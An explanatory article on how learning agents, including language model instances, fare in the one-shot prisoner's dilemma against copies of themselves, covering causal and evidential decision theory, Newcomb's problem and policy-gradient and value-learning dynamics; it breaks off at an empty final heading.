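# Learning agents playing against copies of themselves

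## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. A copy of it is another agent with the same learning algorithm, the same learned parameters (the stored numbers that determine its behaviour), or both. Agents often meet copies of themselves. For example, developers train game-playing programs against their current version, and many instances of one language model may work side by side. Whether two copies learn to help or betray each other depends on what they share and on how training assigns credit for a reward that both influenced. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, which game theorists and philosophers have argued over since the 1950s.

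### The game and its payoffs

Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. Each will serve less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they serve longer than if both had kept silent. Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment with these payoffs in early 1950, in which they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

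Prison terms are awkward to calculate with, so take points instead. Cooperating costs you 1 point and gives the other player 2. Your own score is then:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You defect | 2 | 0 |

The encyclopedia entry tells a story with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must decide whether to give theirs to the other. If each values the other's cap at twice their own, and keeping what they have counts as zero, the scores are those in the table.

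Players may also choose at random. Let p be the probability that you cooperate and q the probability that the other player does. Your expected payoff is

u(p,q) = 2q − p,

since you collect 2 whenever the other player cooperates and pay 1 whenever you do. Putting in zeros and ones gives back the table: u(1,1) = 1, u(0,0) = 0, u(0,1) = 2 and u(1,0) = −1. Most prisoner's dilemmas are less tidy. Their formula has a further term in p times q, because the gain from defecting usually depends on what the other player does. In this game the gain is always 1, and the term cancels. One convenient result is that the formula still holds when the two players' random choices tend to coincide.

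Your probability of cooperating, p, appears in u(p,q) only with a minus sign, so for any fixed q you do best by setting p to zero. Defecting therefore strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives you a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same holds for the other player, so you both get 0 when you could have had 1 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone goes from 1 to 2.

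Flood and Dresher seem to have thought that the game counted against treating Nash equilibria as the natural solutions of games, and their two colleagues, who played it a hundred times, did not defect in every round. John Nash replied that a hundred rounds are a different game from one round. When more rounds are to come, a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier. This can sustain cooperation, called reciprocity, even between players who do not resemble each other. The puzzle about copies is therefore sharpest in a single round, where neither player can retaliate.

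### Playing against a twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy of you that decides by the same procedure from the same information. You are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Robert Nozick described a version of this dilemma in 1969, in the paper that introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. In Newcomb's problem, you face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

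Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. He rewrites the prisoners' payoffs so that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each prisoner who declines it gets the other a million. Each prisoner can then have a thousand and may also get a million, but nothing they do now affects whether they get the million. They get it only if their partner declines the thousand. Newcomb's problem differs only in this last condition, because the player gets the million only if someone predicted that the player would decline the thousand.

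Lewis then removes that difference in steps. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nobody has to form a belief either, as long as some process takes place whose outcome could support a prediction. The best such process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the chooser in a replica of the chooser's situation to see what it does. Another person in the same situation is already a replica of the chooser, though perhaps a poor one. Lewis concludes that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

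The puzzle arises even if the replica is very poor. With Lewis's payoffs, you only have to expect the two choices to match more than 50.05% of the time, because a million is so much more than a thousand. In the points game, where cooperating gives the other player only twice what you give up, the threshold is 75% by the same calculation. Not everyone accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hurley and Bermúdez, who argue that the two puzzles differ significantly.

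The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter approached the twin case through a game with twenty players. In a 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he described writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) as a single move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

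Hofstadter hoped the friends would reason that if logic settles the right answer, it settles the same answer for all of them, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without influencing each other. So the only outcomes worth comparing are all C and all D, and all C is better. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on it, and so on. Always cooperating is still best if the players can randomise. If both players in a two-person game cooperate with the same probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which rises until p reaches 1. In the points game, u(p,p) = 2p − p = p, which is also highest at p = 1.

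Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. The cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports had mostly not followed the argument either; one flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The result is weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, because the friends were not copies of one another and had no strong reason to think they would all reason alike. Hofstadter conceded that anyone who thinks their decision is independent of everyone else's should defect. That reason for defecting does not apply against a twin, which by definition reasons the same way as the player.

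### The case for defecting and the case for cooperating

Philosophers have two main theories of what to do here. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome given that you perform it, counting whatever the act is evidence for. Both average the possible payoffs, weighted by probability, and differ only in which probabilities they use. In the notation of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophy paper on rivals to both theories, EDT weights each state of the world s by P(s | a), its probability given that you do a. CDT uses P(s | do(a)), its probability if an outside intervention set your act to a without changing anything causally prior to the act.

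Under causal decision theory (CDT), your choice doesn't change the probability q that your copy cooperates. Your expected payoff is 2q − 1 if you cooperate and 2q if you defect, so you defect whatever q is.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives an argument about Newcomb's problem that also applies to twins. A friend who has seen which button your copy pressed, and who wants you to score as highly as possible, would advise you to defect whichever button it was. You already know what the advice would be, so you can act on it without hearing it. The obvious objection is that people who reason this way get 0 when paired with their copies, while cooperators get 1. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers the same objection in Newcomb's problem by saying that whether or not the million is waiting, we have no choice between taking it and leaving it. Likewise, a defector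 whose copy defects never had the chance to get the extra 2 points that come from a copy's cooperation. The choice was between 0 and −1, and the defector chose correctly. Lewis held to this "no matter how much alike the two partners may be".

The case for cooperating is that exact copies make the same choice, so two of the table's four outcomes cannot occur. The argument from dominance compares 2 with 1 and 0 with −1, and each comparison includes a payoff from one of those impossible outcomes. On this view, an agent should ignore payoffs it knows it will not get, which leaves 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The argument can also hold when the copy is not exact. In the textbook chapter's example, two prisoners serve one year each if both keep silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight years. If you are 80% confident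 that your partner will choose as you do, you can expect to serve 2.4 years if you keep silent and 4 if you confess.

Many philosophers are wary of EDT because of a different sort of example. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a well-known one in which an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining, although abstaining doesn't protect you. Defenders reply that the craving is already evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, Ellery Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has the evidence about the prediction that its choice would have supplied, so EDT recommends taking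 both boxes. If that is right, a sufficiently self-aware follower of EDT might defect against its twin. Critics answer that real agents often lack such self-knowledge, or do not choose strictly by their beliefs and desires.

Some newer theories recommend cooperating without treating your choice as mere evidence of what your copy will do. In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, you ask which output of your decision procedure would be best. In updateless decision theory, as the Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes it, you pick the best overall mapping from observations to actions. Under both theories, you and your copy are carrying out one decision. Philosophers still disagree. In a 2020 survey reported in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers would take both boxes and 31.2% would take one.

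A causal decision theorist can accept that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, while still insisting that taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose. Similarly, before an agent is copied, it is possible to cause both players to have a disposition to cooperate. This bears directly on trained agents, because training instils dispositions without first settling which theory of choice is correct.

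### How a learning agent arrives at a choice

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and is then adjusted slightly based on that number. In the points game, the reward is the agent's score for the round. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Policies are usually probabilistic, and in this game a policy is just the number p, though a large neural network may use billions of parameters to produce it.

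One way to train a policy is to nudge its parameters in whatever direction raises the expected reward. That direction is the policy gradient. The agent cannot see it directly and has to estimate it from play. After each round the algorithm makes the action just taken a little more probable if the reward was better than some baseline, such as the recent average, and a little less probable if it was worse. Written out, the change in the parameters θ is

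Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a),

where R is the reward, b the baseline, α a small step size, and ∇ log π(a) the direction in parameter space that makes the action a more likely. Say the recent average is 0.5. An agent that cooperates and scores 1 becomes slightly more inclined to cooperate. If it cooperates and scores −1, it becomes less inclined to, and by a larger step.

Other algorithms keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. These estimates are Q-values. After taking action a and receiving R, the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards what it got:

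Q(a) ← Q(a) + α (R − Q(a)).

If the Q-value of cooperating is 0, the step size is 0.1 and a round of cooperation earns 1 point, the new Q-value is 0.1. The agent usually picks the action with the higher Q-value and occasionally tries the other to keep both estimates up to date. In games with many rounds, the estimate also includes later rewards.

Neither update uses the fact that the other player is a copy. The reward after a round of cooperation includes 2 points if the copy cooperated too, but it doesn't show why the copy did so, and the agent may have no representation of the copy at all. Under the payoff u(p,q) = 2q − p, lowering p increases the payoff if q stays fixed, while raising p increases it if q rises along with p. An agent that never reasons about its copy will still end up with some value of p, so does the training rule tend to lower p or raise it?

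## What copies can share: algorithm, parameters or random draw

Whether q rises and falls with p depends on what the two copies share, and people use "copy" to mean at least three different relationships.

Two agents may share only a learning algorithm. Each starts from its own parameters, plays its own rounds and makes its own updates, so their policies can differ. For example, one may cooperate 80% of the time while the other has already converged to defecting.

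Copies may instead share parameters. Then p and q are always equal, because the same parameters produce both, but each agent still samples its own action. If p is 0.5, the two agents choose differently in half of all rounds.

Finally, copies may share both the parameters and the random draw. A program can cooperate with probability 0.5 by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperating if it falls below 0.5. If both copies use the same number, they always act alike. They also always act alike if their policy is deterministic (it involves no randomness) and they receive identical input. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) models a probabilistic policy as a deterministic one that observes a source of randomness before choosing. In this model, copies with separate draws are deterministic copies that received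 different inputs.

The twins in philosophers' thought experiments usually share everything, so they are certain to act alike. Lewis also allowed for much worse replicas, such as a small working scale model of the chooser or beads on an abacus. In self-play, the program normally uses its current policy for both sides and samples a move for each, so the copies share parameters but not random draws. Two instances of one language model also share weights (the model's parameters) but sample their words separately. If the developer sets the model to always pick the most likely next word, two instances with identical prompts will act alike, except in rare cases where a hardware rounding difference changes a close choice. Two models trained by the same recipe from different random starting points share only the algorithm.

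Copies that share parameters average p points per round whether or not they also share the random draw. Sharing the draw does change how much one copy's action reveals about the other's, which is what matters in evidential decision theory (EDT).

### When the evidence favours cooperating

Let the correlation r be how much likelier the copy is to cooperate given that you cooperate than given that you defect:

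r = P(copy cooperates | you cooperate) − P(copy cooperates | you defect).

With V for the value that EDT gives an act, the points game gives

V(cooperate) = 2 P(copy cooperates | you cooperate) − 1

V(defect) = 2 P(copy cooperates | you defect).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 2r − 1, so an EDT agent cooperates exactly when 2r > 1 and is indifferent when r = 1/2. The 2 is the other player's gain from the agent's cooperation and the 1 is the agent's own loss, so with other payoffs the agent cooperates when r times the gain exceeds the loss. In biology, the same inequality is called Hamilton's rule. It gives the condition under which natural selection favours one animal helping another, with r as their relatedness.

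Causal decision theory (CDT) does not take r into account. In the causal graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw for a CDT agent, the twins' source code is a common cause of both policies, and no arrow runs from one twin's policy to the other's. So a CDT agent defects even if it chooses a whole policy rather than a single act. Functional decision theory uses a different graph, in which changing your policy changes what the shared code does everywhere, including in your twin.

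The condition 2r > 1 is equivalent to the 75% threshold in Lewis's argument. Lewis defines reliability as the average of two conditional probabilities: that the replica matches you given that you take one option, and that it matches you given that you take the other. That average equals (1 + r)/2, which is 75% when r is 1/2. It can be very different from how often the two choices match. If two copies each cooperate 90% of the time with separate draws, they match in 82% of rounds. But your copy cooperates with probability 90% whatever you do, so the average is (90% + 10%)/2 = 50%, and r is zero. Lewis notes that if both partners are apt to choose at random, the two theories may agree and both recommend defecting.

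### Three beliefs about your own policy

Suppose you and your copy have the same parameters, and therefore the same p, but separate random draws. Then r depends on what you already believe about p.

| What you believe about p | Chance that the copy cooperates if you cooperate | Chance that the copy cooperates if you defect | r | V(cooperate) | V(defect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
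| It could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| It is either 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If you know p, your own action tells you only how your own draw came out, and EDT recommends defecting.

If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, your action is a sample of size one from the policy you share. The probability that both of you cooperate is the average of p² over the interval, which is 1/3. You cooperate half the time, so the probability that your copy cooperates given that you do is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. By symmetry, the probability that your copy cooperates given that you defect is 1/3. Your action is evidence about your copy's, but it is too weak to justify giving up a point by cooperating, so EDT still recommends defecting.

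If p is either 0 or 1, a single action settles which, and EDT recommends cooperating.

One formula covers all three beliefs. If m is the average value you expect p to have, then

r = Var(p) / (m(1 − m)),

where Var(p) is the variance of your belief about p. The denominator is the variance of a single action, so r is the share of your uncertainty about an action that comes from not knowing the policy, as opposed to the luck of the draw. EDT cooperates when that share is more than half. For example, if you think you are equally likely to be a 90% cooperator or a 10% cooperator, r is 0.64 and you should cooperate. With 80% and 20%, r falls to 0.36 and you should defect.

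With a shared draw, r is 1 even if you know that p is 0.7, because the same random number determines both your act and your copy's. Your act would stop being evidence about your copy's only if you also knew the number.

When the copies share only an algorithm, r depends on how strongly you think p and q are correlated. If you believe the algorithm leads every training run to the same policy, but have no idea whether that policy cooperates or defects, r is close to 1. If you think each run reaches a different policy for unrelated reasons, r is close to 0. Separate learners can also come to act alike by accident while they are learning. Lewis remarks that two partners may be alike because they are both rational, or because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

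### The tickle defence

The case where you know p contains the main idea of the *tickle defence*, Ellery Eells's argument that self-knowledge brings EDT into line with CDT. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with an example. Suppose your left little finger tickles whenever the predictor in Newcomb's problem has put the million in the box, and never otherwise. Once you have noticed whether it tickles, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box, because the tickle *screens off* that evidence. In Eells's argument, an agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires screens off the evidence in the same way, and philosophers call it a metatickle.

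If copies have separate draws and you know p, your copy cooperates with probability p whichever act you perform, so r is zero and EDT defects just as CDT does. On this view, cooperation with a copy depends on not knowing p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Paul Horwich that an agent might know what it believes and wants without knowing how these produce its choice, and might doubt that it maximises expected utility at all. A neural network is an extreme example, because even with a full list of its own parameters, it would still have to run them to find out what p they produce. A developer can't easily supply the answer either. If the developer measures how often a language model cooperates on some prompt and adds the figure to the prompt, this changes the prompt, and the figure only describes the model's behaviour on the old one.

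Another reply is that an agent does not yet know its policy while it is deliberating, because the policy is partly what it is working out. MacDermott and colleagues build this into their version of the twin prisoner's dilemma. You see that your opponent has your source code and know that it will compile into the same policy for both of you, but you can learn what that policy does only by deciding. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) makes a similar assumption about agents that are part of the world they are modelling. Such an agent does not know its own future actions, and its model must give every available action a probability above zero, because it cannot condition on an event of probability zero. For this agent, p can approach 0 or 1 but never reach either. This makes little difference, since r is still 0.96 if p is either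 0.01 or 0.99.

Isaac Levi objected to this calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that people have no degrees of belief about what they will do while they are deliberating. If so, r is undefined, because calculating each conditional probability in it requires dividing by the probability of the deliberator's own act. James Joyce answered that deliberators can sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including their own acts.

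Even an agent that starts out ignorant of its policy learns about that policy while deliberating. Someone who is 95% sure that they will cooperate already has most of the evidence that cooperating would give them. Brian Skyrms modelled this process for Newcomb's problem, as Huttegger recounts. In the model, the agent grows more confident of choosing whichever act currently looks better, and r shrinks to zero as the agent approaches certainty about which act it will choose.

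The same model works for the points game. Let x be your current probability that you will end up cooperating, and suppose for illustration that r = 4x(1 − x), which is 1 when x is 0.5 and 0 when you are certain what you will do. Then 2r > 1 when x is between about 0.15 and 0.85. If you start in that range, you become more inclined to cooperate until x reaches about 0.85, where you stop because defecting would look better if x were any higher. If you start below 0.15, you become less inclined to cooperate until you are certain to defect. So self-knowledge doesn't reliably lead an EDT agent to defect, and can leave it leaning towards cooperation without ever deciding.

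Huttegger thinks Skyrms stops the process too early. When the agent stalls, it still believes its act is correlated with the state of the world, so it has more to learn about itself. Huttegger therefore adds the assumption that the correlation keeps shrinking to zero, whichever way the agent is leaning. Deliberation then ends in taking both boxes from any starting point, though it may move towards taking one box at first. The equivalent for copies is mutual defection. Huttegger presents this as a limited reconciliation, since the two theories can still conflict when an agent doesn't expect to be fully effective as an agent.

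That added assumption is easier to accept for copies that sample separately than for deterministic ones. A deterministic copy with identical input mirrors every change of mind, even one at the last moment. An agent that knew itself well enough to screen off the act would already know what it was going to do, so it would have nothing left to decide. The tickle defence is therefore weakest in the perfect-twin case, which philosophers argue about most, and strongest in cases like a self-play run, where p is a definite number and each side makes its own draw.

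EDT agents may also have a reason to avoid learning about themselves. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An EDT agent refuses because it would take both boxes once it had seen the contents. If an EDT agent and its copy are each offered an exact reading of p before they play, the agent could decline for the same reason.

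### Identical weights, slightly different prompts

Two instances of a language model rarely get exactly the same prompt. For example, one prompt might call its reader Player 1 and the other Player 2. The instances still share all their parameters, but because their inputs differ, one can cooperate with probability p and the other with probability q. The model could even cooperate as Player 1 and defect as Player 2.

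Suppose you are one of the instances, the model is close to deterministic, and you have no idea whether it cooperates or defects. If the change of wording has probability e of flipping your copy's choice, then r = 1 − 2e, and EDT cooperates as long as e is below 25%. Randomness in the policy lowers this limit. If you think you are either a 90% or a 10% cooperator, and a flip would swap the two, then r = 0.64(1 − 2e), and e has to be below about 11%. A different date in the prompt would probably flip very few choices. A line in one prompt stating that the other instance has already moved might flip many more, because it can lead to different reasoning. Developers could also reduce the guesswork by telling each instance how similar the other one is.

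A shared random draw can keep two instances' actions correlated even when their prompts differ slightly. If p is 0.7, q is 0.6 and both instances use the same random number, they act differently only when the number falls between 0.6 and 0.7. Then r is 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, even if both instances know p and q. With separate draws and the same knowledge, r would be zero. This effect is not reliable in language models, because they make a new draw for every word. Once two chains of reasoning diverge, the instances no longer use the same random number for the same choice.

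The value of r also depends on what the person or instance estimating it knows. A developer who ran this pair of prompts a thousand times with separate draws should find no correlation between the instances' choices, because the weights and prompts fix p and q, and the draws are independent. An instance choosing for the first time doesn't have those thousand results, so r may be well above 1/2 from its perspective.

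## Why independent learners defect in the one-shot game

An agent that reasons about its copy can estimate r and act on it, but most learning algorithms never form such an estimate. An *independent learner* updates from its own actions and rewards and treats the other agent as part of the environment. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, this treatment is exact when the other agent's policy is fixed but fails when the other agent is also learning, as it is when two copies train together. In the points game, this false assumption doesn't change which way a learner moves, but it explains why the learner's score can get worse as it learns.

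### The own-action gradient

The own-action gradient is the change in your payoff when your policy shifts slightly and your copy's stays put. For u(p,q) = 2q − p it is

∂u/∂p = −1.

The effect of changing p doesn't depend on the copy's policy q. On its own, raising p by 0.1 lowers your payoff by 0.1 points, whether the copy always cooperates, never cooperates, or is about to make the same change.

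In most games the gradient does depend on q. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, give a formula for any game with two players and two actions. Rearranged, it is

∂u/∂p = q [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] + (1 − q) [u(1,0) − u(0,0)].

Each bracket is what you gain by cooperating instead of defecting, for one of the other player's two moves, and the formula averages the two. In the points game both brackets are −1. In any prisoner's dilemma both are negative, because you score higher by defecting whatever the other player does. The gradient therefore always points towards defection, though its size may vary.

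Singh and colleagues proved that if two players each follow their own gradient in very small steps, and their strategies converge, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. In some games the strategies circle forever, but the players' average payoffs still approach those of an equilibrium. The points game is an easy case because both gradients are constant, so p and q fall until they reach zero.

### Following the gradient down from 0.5

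A trained agent adjusts parameters and not p itself. The simplest example is a softmax policy with a single parameter θ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

p is 0.5 when θ is 0 and stays between 0 and 1 for every θ. It increases with θ at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient of the payoff with respect to θ is −p(1 − p).

The agent has to estimate this from play. Suppose you and your copy both have p = 0.5 and make separate draws, and the baseline is the average payoff of 0.5. The update multiplies the reward minus the baseline by ∇ log π(a), which is 1 − p after you cooperate and −p after you defect. With a step size of 1, the four possible rounds have these effects:

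| You | Your copy | Reward minus baseline | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperates | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Cooperate | Defects | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Defect | Cooperates | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Defect | Defects | −0.5 | +0.25 |

All four rounds are equally likely, so the average change is −0.25, which is −p(1 − p). Rounds in which you match your copy do push you towards cooperating, but the mismatched rounds push three times as hard the other way. (If the copies shared a random draw, only the matching rounds would occur and p would rise.)

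The same calculation works for any p, q and baseline b. The average change is

p(1 − p)(2q − 1 − b) − p(1 − p)(2q − b) = −p(1 − p).

Your copy's contribution, 2q, appears in both terms and cancels. With separate draws, you are as likely to receive the copy's 2 points after defecting as after cooperating, so on average they don't reinforce either action.

Now let both copies start at 0.5 and repeatedly make this average update:

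| Updates made | p, which is also the payoff against itself | Payoff against the policy one update earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 0.129 | 0.158 |

Cooperation falls below 10% after 13 updates but takes more than a hundred to fall below 1%. The slowdown comes from softmax. When p is small, the agent seldom cooperates, so it has few chances to learn that cooperating earns less reward than defecting, and each change in θ also has less effect on p. A little cooperation late in training may therefore only mean that training is unfinished.

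Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive a continuous version of this process for a whole population. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. If b is 2 and c is 1, the payoffs are those of the points game with 1 added to each. Their policies have one parameter for each action, and in a single round p changes at the rate

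dp/dt = −2αc p²(1 − p)²,

where α is the learning rate. The 2 comes from having two parameters that move in opposite directions. They prove that under these average dynamics the whole population converges to pure defection, whatever spread of policies it starts with, if agents either always keep their partners or always change them.

Cooperation can grow in their model if agents keep a partner only after both have cooperated, because cooperators then spend more time with each other. But this requires policies to vary enough across the population. Agents that share parameters all have the same p, so no partner is more cooperative than any other.

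### Why the score falls in self-play

In self-play the opponent is always the current policy, so the average payoff is u(p,p) = p. Over ten updates of gradient ascent, it falls from 0.5 to 0.129. A developer might reasonably suspect a sign error, because gradient ascent is supposed to increase the payoff.

Each new policy scores higher than the one it replaces when both play against the old opponent, so the update is not an error. The initial policy scores 0.5 against itself, and the policy after one update would score 0.562 against the initial one. But the copy has made the same update, so the new policy scores 0.438. In general, an agent that lowers p, its probability of cooperating, by d gains d, but it loses 2d when its copy does the same, for a net loss of d.

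The definition of self-play in *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) holds the opponent fixed, even though the opponent is the agent itself. Let f(w,x) be the payoff to an agent with parameters w against an opponent with parameters x. The training direction is the derivative of f with respect to w alone, evaluated at w = x. When the parameter is p, this derivative is −1, whereas the derivative of f(x,x), in which both copies change together, is +1.

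The usual arguments that gradient ascent improves a score assume that the scoring function stays fixed during training. The analysis of policy-gradient self-play in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) needs an extra term because each update changes the opponent and therefore the objective. In the points game, the agent raises its score, 2q − p, by moving p towards 0, but each time the copy updates, it lowers q, which reduces the agent's score at every value of p.

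A developer can tell this apart from a bug by saving old versions of the policy and playing the new version against them. In the points game, the new version should score better against any saved opponent than the old version did, even while the self-play score falls.

Something similar happens to language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They called the two actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average result of a group of attempts. Every model's average reward started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it.

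The same team also used a negotiation game in which two players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. Models trained on their own reward scored about 51 points against models trained to maximise the pair's total reward, but only 27.5 against each other. When two models trained on total reward played each other, each scored about 50. The selfish models had therefore learned a strategy that did slightly better against cooperators and much worse against itself. When Piche and colleagues instead trained a model against a frozen opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, the trained model's reward rose during training.

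These games had many rounds, so the models could have learned to punish defection. Their decline is therefore not a pure case of the one-shot argument. Much simpler learners can fail the same way. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that an isolated pair of selfish gradient learners converges to mutual defection even though their strategies can react to each other's moves.

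### Value learners and ratifiable policies

Agents that keep a Q-value for each action don't calculate a policy gradient. The main result about them is in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). In a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they may also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is the probability with which it chooses each action.

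One of their examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the car may learn that careful driving is better. But if such cars become known for driving carefully, other drivers may start cutting them off. The car compared actions only under its random policy, so it could not learn what would happen under a different one.

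The paper's version of Newcomb's problem has one state and two actions. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its random draw will come out. If the policy takes one box with probability p, then taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Taking both boxes pays 5 more in either case. Dividing these rewards by 5 and subtracting 1 gives the points game against a copy that shares the agent's parameters but makes its own random draw. The paper's proofs about this version of Newcomb's problem therefore also apply to the points game.

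A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability is among the best, given that the agent follows the policy. Defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating at every value of p, so no policy that sometimes cooperates is ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy is to always defect (p = 0), although always cooperating (p = 1) has the highest payoff.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy if its Q-values become accurate and it increasingly picks the action with the higher value. Suppose an agent settled on cooperating with probability p = 0.7. Its Q-values would approach 0.4 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and it would then defect almost all the time. So it can't have settled at 0.7, and the same goes for every other p above zero. At p = 0 the values are −1 and 0, so defecting already has the higher value and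 the agent stays there.

In a symmetric game, both players have the same options and payoffs. A policy in such a game is ratifiable against an opponent that follows the same policy exactly when both players following it is a Nash equilibrium, because both conditions require every action the policy uses to be a best response to that policy. The only Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, so a value learner that converges while playing its copy converges to defection.

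That outcome is specific to the game. In a coordination game where two copies get 2 points each for both choosing *a*, 1 each for both choosing *b* and nothing for a mismatch, always choosing *a*, always choosing *b* and choosing *a* one third of the time are all ratifiable. The theorem allows the best outcome in this game but doesn't guarantee it.

A value learner that converges in the points game thus acts as causal decision theory recommends, although it has no theory of causes. It learns how many points each action earns while its policy, and therefore its copy's policy, stays the same. Evidential decision theory recommends the same action to an agent that knows p and draws its action separately from its copy, because r is then zero.

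*Performative reinforcement learning*, which studies environments that change in response to the deployed policy, has a similar problem. A developer can deploy a policy, retrain it in the environment that results, and repeat until the policy stops changing. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods of this kind aim for a stable policy that may not be optimal. In the points game, retraining against the deployed copy leads to defection in one step, and further retraining doesn't change that.

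### Scoring actions or whole policies

An earlier experiment might seem to contradict this result. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) applied unmodified reinforcement learning algorithms to Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and found that the algorithms end up maximising expected utility. Maximising expected utility is usually taken to mean choosing one box in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, and it means defecting in the prisoner's dilemma if the other player's choice is independent of yours.

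A value learner can learn to take one box if the prediction tracks its action and not only its policy. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the agent's action with some fixed accuracy. The reward then depends only on what the agent does, and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Likewise, if a copy in the points game matched a value learner's action with a fixed probability, the learner would cooperate if that probability were above the 75% threshold from Lewis's argument.

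An agent can also do better by scoring whole policies. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that estimates the value of many candidate policies and follows the best. In their Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, the opaque box may hold $10, and the predictor reads the agent's policy with some error. The agent took one box when the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy with these payoffs.

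The agent in that experiment already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Its usual focus on worst cases also made no difference, because chance was the only source of uncertainty in the environment. It took one box because it compared policies and let the prediction change with the policy. An agent that scored policies this way in the points game would maximize u(p,p) = p and choose p = 1.

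### What the result depends on

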